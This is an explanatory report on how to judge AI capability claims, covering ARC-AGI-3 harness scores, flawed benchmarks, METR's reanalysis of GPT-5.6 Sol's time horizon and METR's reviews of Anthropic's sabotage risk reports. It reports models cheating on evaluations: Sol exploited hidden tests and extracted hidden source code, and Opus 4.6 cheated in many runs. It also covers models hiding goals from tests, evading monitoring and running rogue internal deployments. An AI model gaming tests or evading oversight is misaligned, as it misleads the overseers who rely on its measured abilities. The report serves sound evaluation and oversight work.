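ARC Prize's newer test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan its moves, and it scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize produced both scores itself, using the same model and set of games.

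The two harnesses differ in what information Astra retains between moves. On the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it writes. On the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier moves, and the software condenses a long history so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
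| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, so the 37 points between them don't measure the effect of the harness alone. At matching settings, the gap ranges from 36 points at the max setting to 80 at the low setting, where Astra scored 17.5% on one harness and 98.0% on the other. The reasoning setting changes scores a lot on the Standard harness but hardly at all on the other.

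In July, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the older official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every step. On the public games, it scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condensed the history instead of cutting it.

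OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score and had tested its own model on public games. ARC Prize's September runs are good independent evidence that memory matters this much, although they used a newer model and different games.

The two organisations want to measure different things. ARC Prize wants a minimal interface that is the same for every company, and thinks a truly general AI should solve the games with only its own notes. OpenAI thinks a test should match how people use the model, and its products keep the reasoning. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, although it may still favour models that write good notes. The higher score matters more for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because an attacker can switch on the same features. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on the official harness, and a reviewer who saw only that number could have concluded that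 the model was unable to learn such games.

A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage had made the same mismatched comparison.

Companies have made similar comparisons themselves. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes how OpenAI announced GPT-4o in 2024 with a score of 88.7% on a general knowledge test. OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, but compared its score with those of other models tested without such a prompt. Under the same conditions as the other models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI's caption mentioned the prompt for GPT-4o but did not make clear that the other models had gone without it.

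### Why outsiders often can't repeat a test

Testers can't rerun a model that has been withdrawn, and OpenAI has withdrawn even the public o3. Products can also change during testing. Partway through SecureBio's assessment of ChatGPT agent, the system stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's. Developers could avoid much of this trouble by keeping old versions available to outside testers under fixed names.

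Published scores can change. Fortune found that OpenAI altered several figures in its Astra announcement after publication. Sol's score on one hacking test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI said the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. An outsider trying to reproduce the 11.5% would have failed even with a sound method. Reviewers should save a dated copy of a claim before they try to reproduce it.

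Keeping questions secret protects a test from leaks but leaves very few people able to run it. Epoch AI can publish results for any model on the problems OpenAI commissioned, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Sometimes the test-maker grades runs it didn't carry out. Epoch's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* includes 16 runs of ChatGPT agent that OpenAI carried out and Epoch graded. Outside grading can catch scoring mistakes, but the developer still chooses the settings and which runs to submit.

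Many reruns are too expensive. ARC Prize tested Astra at six reasoning settings on each harness, and the 12 results cost about $360,000 in total. A reviewer with less money could repeat only the result that a claim depends on, such as Astra's 99.9%, which cost about $19,000.

A cheaper rerun that leaves out unfinished tasks can be worse than no rerun. When ARC Prize tested the public o3 on its high reasoning setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from about 30%, if every missing answer counted as a failure, to about 93%, if every one counted as a success. ARC Prize found that the easier puzzles tended to finish first, so it left the result off its leaderboard.

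Evaluators who want to test a model before release depend on the developer for access. SecureBio had the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for one week. For Sol, it received several versions and had to rely on OpenAI to say which one represented the model that would go on sale. Evaluators can check this by repeating a few tests on the released model. Some also depend on developers for money or computing time, as Epoch did for FrontierMath and ARC Prize did for the credits it used to test o3.

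An evaluator that depends on the developer has a reason to avoid offending it. Such evaluators do sometimes publish unfavorable results. Epoch published its 10%, and SecureBio reported that Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refuse over 90%. But readers can't know about results that an evaluator decided not to publish.

### Errors that every rerun shares

If the answer key is wrong, two testers who use it will agree with each other and both be wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total.

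OpenAI and Epoch had both tested o3 well before these corrections, so some of the errors probably affected both scores. An exact rerun could not have revealed them. Epoch had also pooled many runs by different models and estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within their reach. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, some of that limit presumably came from the test, though a reader could easily have attributed it to the models.

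A new test can avoid inheriting such errors. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 mathematical problems that Epoch announced on 1 September 2026 and that nobody had solved by August. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The problems have no known solutions that could leak and no answer key that could contain errors, although someone could still mistranslate a problem into Lean. A model's failure on these problems would not refute a high score on the original FrontierMath, because unsolved problems are much harder.

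First Proof, another fresh test, uses research-level questions that mathematicians can grade. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that in June the best model got six or seven of the ten questions basically right. With only ten questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83% for six correct answers and from 40% to 89% for seven. The result would therefore fit both a developer's claim of an 80% success rate on such questions and a critic's estimate of 45%.

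## Recomputing the result under other assumptions: METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Repeating a measurement takes money and access to the model. A reviewer with neither can still recompute a published score from the original runs, using different rules for which runs to include, how to grade them and how to combine them. This method, adversarial reanalysis, shows whether a conclusion still holds under the other choices a reasonable analyst might have made.

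In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which one choice changed the result from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's main time horizon uses a 50% success rate and a suite made up mostly of software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve is easiest to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

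odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are even when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, which is close to METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, the model has an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour task. Its 80% horizon, where the odds are four to one, is about 1 hour 10 minutes.

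A program searches for the h and β that make the observed results most likely. METR gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks. It gets confidence intervals by redrawing the families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refitting the curve each time.

For a strong model, h depends on very few tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and that METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or longer, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

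### Three answers from the same runs

METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on the same harness. On one task, Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for scoring such runs:

| Cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
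|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Discarding the doubtful runs produced the widest interval, even though it looks like the neutral option. The upper end was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR explains that discarding left no data for several informative long tasks. Those tasks show where the model starts to fail, and without them hardly any data pull the fitted curve down.

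Discarding runs in which the model cheated also favours the model if it cheats mostly when it can't find an honest solution. For example, if Sol attempted a 20-hour task six times, solved it honestly once and cheated five times, its success rate on the task would be 17% with cheating counted as failure and 100% with those runs discarded.

The usual rule may instead give too low a figure, 11.3 hours, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if the loophole hadn't been there. The true figure could also be lower, since any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. Counting all detected cheating as success is the hardest rule to defend, because finding the answer to a week-long task in a hidden file doesn't show that a model can do the task.

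### What METR's conclusion rested on

METR wrote that it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together led it to believe that Sol was "not significantly beyond the state-of-the-art" in software and research.

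The benchmark scores were presumably real measurements, and a much more capable model would have scored higher. METR could weigh them, but it did not name the tests or report the results. Its readers therefore got only process evidence, namely that OpenAI had supplied some scores and that METR found them reassuring.

The trend is weaker support. It gives a sensible expectation for a new model before anyone has tested it, but METR would have had the same expectation whatever Sol could do. It is least useful for detecting a model that has jumped ahead of the trend, which is the most important case to catch in a safety evaluation.

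Matching its rivals also doesn't show that Sol is below the Critical threshold unless they are below it too. The strongest published comparison was Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon METR had estimated at 16 hours or more, at the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

METR's published measurements don't establish its conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right. METR was unusually open about the weakness of its data. It published all three figures when it could have reported only 11.3 hours and mentioned the cheating in a footnote. Readers would then have seen a model slightly behind Mythos Preview and had no reason to ask for more.

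### An earlier conclusion that held up better

In November 2025, METR ran similar checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model. The standard analysis gave a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out seven tasks that METR considered faulty raised the standard estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting cheating as success raised the standard estimate by 42%, to 3 hours 50 minutes, whereas the same change raised Sol's at least 24-fold.

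METR had looked for faulty tasks only among failed runs, which it noted biases the correction upwards. Excluding the same tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

METR reported the effect of each change separately. If the effects multiply, making both changes gives a time horizon of about 4 hours 55 minutes, which is still modest. But METR's claim was about the models OpenAI might build over the following six months, for which it had projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes. It thought most reasonable projections would stay under 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for the catastrophes it was considering.

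Raising the projection in the same proportions gives about 19 hours if cheating counts as success, and about 24 with both changes. These estimates are crude, since a proper recalculation would refit the whole trend. METR didn't say what horizon would be dangerous, so a reader can't tell whether 24 hours would have mattered. A reviewer should recompute the number the claim depends on, which is not always the headline score.

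### Eight results from 40 runs

In an adversarial reanalysis, a reviewer lists every choice that could reasonably have been made differently. These usually concern which runs and tasks to exclude, how to grade doubtful answers, how much weight to give each task, and which curve or statistical model to fit. The reviewer then lists the defensible options for each choice, recomputes the result for every combination, and counts how many fall on the other side of the threshold from the original result.

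Suppose that a developer will treat a model as dangerous if it succeeds in at least 50% of runs on a hacking test. The results of 40 runs are:

| Task family | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits | 15 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Attacking networks | 3 | 6 | 1 | 10 |

Two of the failed network attacks came from a task that lacked a necessary tool. The analyst has three two-way choices, which make eight combinations: whether to count the cheating runs as failures or discard them, whether to keep or drop the two runs on the faulty task, and whether to weight every run equally or both families equally.

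| Cheating runs | Faulty task | Runs weighted equally | Families weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | Kept | 45% | 40% |
| Failures | Dropped | 47% | 44% |
| Discarded | Kept | **53%** | 47% |
| Discarded | Dropped | **56%** | **51%** |

The developer could truthfully publish 45% and declare the model below the threshold, even though the model was above it in three of the eight analyses. A fair report would give the 45%, the range of 40% to 56%, and the three combinations that produce a result above the threshold.

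All three discard the cheating runs, so that is the choice to investigate. The developer could close the loopholes and repeat those six runs, which would do more to settle the matter than a long argument about how to treat the old ones. Two successes without cheating would bring the first analysis to 20 out of 40, exactly at the threshold.

The range of 40% to 56% doesn't account for chance. With 18 successes in 40 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the first analysis alone is about 31% to 60%. The reviewer needs to report both kinds of uncertainty, because more runs would narrow the interval but not resolve the disagreement about cheating.

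### METR's reanalysis of Claude Opus 4.6

METR has done much of this work on its own method. It published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* in March 2026, after finding a mistake in its curve fitting. The program had penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

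The March note then reports about a dozen other ways of fitting the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model at the time by this measure. Across these fits, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two.

Under the usual curve, a model's horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR replaced all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The usual curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

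Another reasonable choice is to use only tasks METR has kept private, in case a model learned the public ones in training. For most models this changed the horizon by 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6 it cut the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did so well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

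Errors in the human times are harder to handle. METR estimates that four out of five of its guessed task lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. The lengths of the longest tasks are therefore likely to be overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR simulated the effect by adding more error to the data, observing how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to data with no error. The table combines that adjustment with several curves.

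| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Usual curve, no adjustment | 11h 59m | 7h 11m |
| Usual curve, adjusted | 7h 38m | 5h 20m |
| Same steepness for every model, adjusted | 7h 51m | 5h 36m |
| Curve that allows occasional failures on easy tasks, adjusted | 7h 4m | 5h 9m |
| Weibull curve, borrowed from survival statistics, adjusted | 6h 49m | 5h 13m |

If a developer had set its threshold at an eight-hour working day, only one of the ten figures, the published one, would have exceeded it. METR warns readers not to rely on the adjusted numbers, because adding a similar amount of error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. It also found that reasonable choices generally gave results within its published confidence intervals. In January, METR (2026) had described those intervals as spanning about a factor of two in each direction,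 and more for the newest models.

The data can sometimes help choose between analyses. METR fitted each curve without one family of tasks and checked how well it predicted the model's results on that family. The version that gives every model's curve the same steepness predicted best. Its adjusted figure for Opus 4.6 implies a little over 8 hours before any adjustment for errors in task length.

Most of these changes lower the 50% horizon, but many raise the 80% horizon. A critic who wanted to make Opus 4.6 look more dangerous could make the same corrections and report the 80% horizon instead.

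### Corrections that moved scores

Errors in grading can shift a result as much as errors in the statistics. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. The bug was in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's time-horizon tasks.

Their example of a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains that the graders had accepted only answers close to those from three manual runs. When the three runs agreed exactly, a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Some questions also had more than one valid reading. Re-grading eight tasks and removing one that had become impossible to complete raised the score from 78% to 95%, so the 17% means 17 percentage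 points. Changing the harness had already raised the score from 42% to 78%.

When the benchmark's creators built it, the best score was around 20% and few of these errors were visible. They appeared when a strong model solved problems in ways the creators had not expected. Grading that seems accurate for weak models can therefore lower scores just as models approach a threshold. The creators checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, and other models may have lost marks in the same way.

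OpenAI audited two widely used software repair benchmarks in 2026. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some problems had tests that required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name.

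The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, so it amounts to about 82 of the full 500, or 16%. OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed, which were the most likely to have faults that lower scores. Faults that let wrong answers pass would be more common among the 362 problems it didn't audit.

OpenAI also found evidence that scores were too high. All the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, which they must have seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

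The two faults make it hard to correct a score. A model that solved 404 of the 500 problems scores 81%. Its score on the 418 problems with no identified fault would be 97% if all its successes were among them, but 89% if 31 of its successes came from the faulty problems. A reader can't choose between these figures without knowing which problems the model solved.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

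The best model's score of 80.3% means it solved 587 tasks, but the agents judged only 531 tasks sound, and the engineers only 482. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Some broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

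Removing the broken tasks on the agents' list could leave that model with a score from 73% to 100%, and using the engineers' list the range is 70% to 100%. So nobody can tell from the published total whether the correction would raise or lower the score. OpenAI uses such tests in its safety decisions, and it acknowledged that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

### When the critic chooses the analysis

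A developer could object that adversarial reanalysis leaves hostile reviewers as free to pick convenient assumptions as developers were before. With five choices and three options for each, there are 243 possible results, and a critic needs only one that looks alarming. Searching through many comparisons produces false findings even without bad intentions, a problem that *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses. A leaderboard of 20 models contains 190 pairs, and if all 20 were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would still produce nine or ten false differences on average.

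The remedy is to report every combination, including those that hurt the reviewer's argument, and to explain why each option is on the list. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026), which examines comparisons between languages in multilingual models, similarly recommends that researchers disclose the conditions they compared and their rule for admitting inputs. The reviewer and developer can also agree on the list before either computes anything, and each can add options.

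Failed calculations belong in the report too. Social scientists call recomputing a result under many defensible choices "multiverse analysis". *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) applies it to published research, with the decisions registered in advance, and found computational problems to be much more common than the literature suggests. METR had one with Opus 4.6. When it added error to the task lengths, a fifth curve sometimes never fell to 50%. METR reported the failure instead of leaving the method out.

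A complete list of analyses can still mislead if people treat it as a vote. In the invented hacking test, three of the eight analyses crossed the threshold, but that does not mean there is a 37.5% chance that the model is dangerous, because the analyses aren't equally good. A developer could also add ten trivial variations of a reassuring analysis and report that only three out of 18 crossed the threshold. The reviewer has to argue for the analyses that cross it, and the developer has to answer those arguments.

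Recomputing a result is easier when the tester publishes its data. METR publishes the raw results and analysis code for its main time-horizon series, and outsiders have used them. An independent analyst built a different statistical model in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, and a statistician who works with METR agreed that the analyst's way of calculating the 80% horizon was correct. Another critic pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that only 14 tasks lay between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for leading models in 2025, and that a company could raise its score by training on those tasks' publicly known topics. A commenter accepted that single measurements were noisy and easy to game, but thought the exponential growth over several years was hard to dispute. The criticism weakens a claim that one model is 20% ahead of another much more than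 it weakens a claim about the long-term trend.

A claim that a model is below a threshold should hold under every analysis that both sides accept as defensible, or the developer should weaken it. The developer can't reasonably be asked to refute every other analysis that someone could invent. For Sol, the disagreement is about the runs in which it cheated. METR could close the loopholes in those tasks and run them again, although the suite would still have only five tasks of 16 hours or more.

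## Judging an external reviewer's endorsement: METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Most readers can't recompute a developer's results, so they rely on someone who has examined them more closely. A developer can make a capability claim much more persuasive by saying that independent experts reviewed it. But readers can't treat the review as evidence for the claim until they know what the experts could see, what they tested, and whether they were free to publish a different verdict.

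Even the word "independent" needs checking. In October 2025, Anthropic released a report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) announced it in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, along with an internal review and an independent review by METR. A LessWrong post, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report*, then described both reviews as independent, although one was by Anthropic's own team.

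### What METR saw in October 2025

Anthropic used "sabotage" to mean a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. It judged this risk very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Its case relied partly on the capability claim that Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks that need more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. METR agreed that the risk was low, and its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in detail how METR reached that view.

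The review took about ten weeks. Anthropic gave METR the full report, including the passages it planned to redact, and a draft of the internal review. Anthropic also supplied sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR could question Anthropic's staff and talk to Apollo Research, another testing group, about an early version of Opus 4. METR said it had never had so much access in an evaluation.

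METR's review consisted almost entirely of reading. METR drew on time horizons it had already measured for Claude models, but it describes no new test of the models for this review. It considered testing Anthropic's monitoring with its own data, but decided against it after talking to Anthropic's researchers, because the data covered different kinds of behaviour. METR's agreement therefore shows that well-informed critics found the argument convincing given Anthropic's evidence, but it is not a second measurement. METR distinguished this kind of review from an assessment in which outsiders build their own case.

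METR couldn't test some of the facts it needed, so it wrote an assurance checklist of ten assumptions for Anthropic to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that silently reduced a relevant capability. Another was that METR's access was good enough to get results comparable to the best Anthropic had seen internally. METR published the assumptions but not Anthropic's answers.

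In one answer, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning Claude writes out before it acts. Such pressure could teach the model to keep bad intentions out of this text, which would make it less informative. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. But METR asked for details in only five areas, and other answers may have contained similar mistakes.

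METR also wanted to compare the answers with what employees believed. Anthropic let it arrange private interviews with staff who hadn't seen the answers, but by publication METR had managed to interview only one. That person's account revealed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in five of the relevant employees knew that an answer was false, interviewing one at random would have a 20% chance of revealing it, and interviewing ten would have an 89% chance.

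METR acknowledged these limits, saying that it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims and that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. A reader who trusts Anthropic to answer honestly can give the endorsement considerable weight, but it is much less useful for judging whether Anthropic is being honest.

The published disagreements are useful even to readers who trust neither METR nor Anthropic, because outsiders can examine the reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with very expensive elicitation, such as taking a vote among 1,000 attempts. Anthropic's system card had no results from such methods. METR did not think this ability would make the model dangerous. It also wanted Anthropic to specify which evidence would change the conclusion if it came out differently, much as Reed and colleagues had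 asked of the model reports.

### Agreement with a weaker argument in March 2026

Anthropic sent METR its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, and METR replied with a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version too. METR published both reviews in March and recommends the first because it covers the report as originally received (METR, 2026).

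Publishing both reviews lets readers see what changed. METR's review of the revised report drops two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic should state more clearly what capabilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in claims that a test could refute. Anyone who read only the second review would not know that the original report had this problem.

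In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the first of the two, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it found significant problems with the reasoning behind three of Anthropic's four main claims. It was "uncertain" about one of them, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. METR also objected that Anthropic had very little evidence setting an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence was the survey of 16 employees.

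METR still agreed with the conclusion partly because of evidence from outside the report. The public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability, and METR wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident. Those weeks are some evidence against a large jump in capability, which someone would probably have noticed. They are weaker evidence against hidden goals, because a model that was good at hiding them would also cause no visible incidents.

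So readers who are told only that METR agrees with a report may think the report is better supported than METR thought it was. A reviewer who endorses a report should say whether the developer's evidence would have been enough on its own. METR did this in its later review of the section on automated research, and concluded that Anthropic's evidence alone probably would not have been enough.

METR's own measurements were less reassuring than Anthropic's account. While measuring time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had used different software and methods of detecting cheating. On a separate set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR used these results, among others, to argue that Anthropic's tests might have missed other bad behaviour, which it could hardly have done by reading Anthropic's evidence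 alone.

METR downgraded or withdrew several objections because of Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions. In these cases, readers often learn that METR was satisfied but not why. METR could sometimes say more. For example, it disclosed that Anthropic had told it privately that an experiment testing whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less concerned about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in other experiments.

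### Who could change or block a review

METR worked under confidentiality agreements with both companies. Sato, who works at METR, listed in a LessWrong comment what METR had removed from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. The table compares that evaluation with five others.

| METR's work | Company's power over publication | Effect METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, pilot sabotage report (October 2025) | Review before publication | No changes |
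| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 sabotage report (March 2026) | Redactions and a general veto | One minor issue reworded to reveal less about training |
| Anthropic, automated research (May 2026) | Redactions and a general veto | No redactions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (2025) | Review before publication | Removed checklist details, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report |
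| OpenAI, gpt-oss (October 2025) | Review and approval | Removed a reference to a confidential draft |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Review and approval by communications and legal staff | No changes to conclusions or tone |

For Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could freely publish anything based only on information that had since become public. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". *Clarifying METR's auditing role* also states that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit, and cites the confidentiality agreements as one reason.

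Anthropic's veto was formally broader, since it could stop the whole review. However, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. That makes the veto harder to use than one over a secret review, which outsiders wouldn't know was missing.

The table can't show whether METR wrote more cautiously because it knew a company would read the draft. METR's criticism of the staff survey suggests it could still be blunt. METR has said it wants future agreements with Anthropic to cover only redactions.

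METR got better terms for a project with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which it tested internal models and reviewed non-public evidence. According to METR (2026), the companies could approve what non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without permission. METR did not think the agents could make these deployments highly robust. The first finding is unflattering to the companies, which is some evidence that METR was free to publish it.

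### What the *Audit Cards* study found

Most evaluation reports give much less detail about such arrangements. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025. Each report received 0, 1 or 2 for how fully it covered each of nine topics, including who the evaluators were, what access they had, and how the company chose and paid them.

| Topic | Average score out of 2 |
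|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| Their access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity: selection, payment and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

Only seven of the 20 reports covered access, computing power or time limits, and only three covered selection, conflicts of interest or contracts. Even those three mostly described arrangements with the people who provided human baselines, not with the evaluators. No report explained what would make its findings out of date, such as extensive further fine-tuning.

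Seven of the 20 came from outside testers (Apollo Research, METR and government institutes). All seven scored zero on integrity, and four scored zero on access. So outside testers were not disclosing the information readers most need to judge an outside endorsement. METR's reviews since then have disclosed far more.

The scores are coarse, and Staufer and colleagues judged only what the reports disclosed. A report could get full marks for its review process if it explained that it had none. A review that measured nothing could also have a perfect audit card, because most of the information on the card is process evidence, which helps readers interpret a measurement when there is one.

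### Questions to ask about any endorsement

**Who chose the reviewer?** Suppose a reviewer endorses 90% of sound claims and 30% of unsound ones. An endorsement is then three times as likely if the claim is sound. But suppose the developer quietly consults three such reviewers, who judge independently, and publishes only one favourable review. It will have one to publish 99.9% of the time if the claim is sound and 66% of the time if it is unsound, so the endorsement is now only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is sound. A reader therefore needs to know how many reviewers the developer approached and whether any of their reviews remain unpublished.

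**Who chose the evidence?** In both sabotage reviews, METR started from Anthropic's argument and asked for more evidence. A review is better if the reviewer can request any record and report which requests the company refused. The reader should also ask how long the reviewer had, since a reviewer can check less in two weeks than in ten.

**What did the reviewer itself measure?** In an endorsement, reviewers should separate their evidence into new tests they ran, raw data they examined, and statements they accepted. For the October 2025 review, Anthropic's answers to the checklist were mostly statements that METR accepted. For Sol, METR ran its own tests, but when they gave no reliable result, it relied partly on scores from OpenAI.

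**Who could block publication?** The reader needs to know what the company was allowed to change or stop as well as what it did change, because a statement that it made no changes means more if it had no veto.

METR's *Featured Research* states that it doesn't accept compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and tokens. METR's *Updates* reports funding commitments from elsewhere of about $71 million over six months, as of August 2026. Declining payment for the assessments removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But experts told Staufer and colleagues that companies give outside evaluators access to their models voluntarily, so an evaluator that takes no money still depends on them for access.

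METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 covered that model and others within a defined scope. It would be out of date for a much stronger model, so Anthropic shouldn't cite it for one without a new review.

### Evidence too dangerous or too secret to publish

When a developer can't safely publish its evidence, it can show the evidence privately to a reviewer. Anthropic's estimates of effective compute show both the value and the limits of doing this. Effective compute is the computing power a model would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic's argument relied partly on Opus 4 being similar to earlier models, so it mattered how much effective compute had increased.

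Anthropic left the estimates out of the public report but showed them to METR, which thought it was reasonable to keep them secret. METR could check whether Anthropic's argument was consistent with the estimates, but it could not directly verify them. Readers who rely on METR therefore still rely on Anthropic's figures. A company could give a reviewer the underlying records, or let the reviewer repeat part of the calculation, without publishing either.

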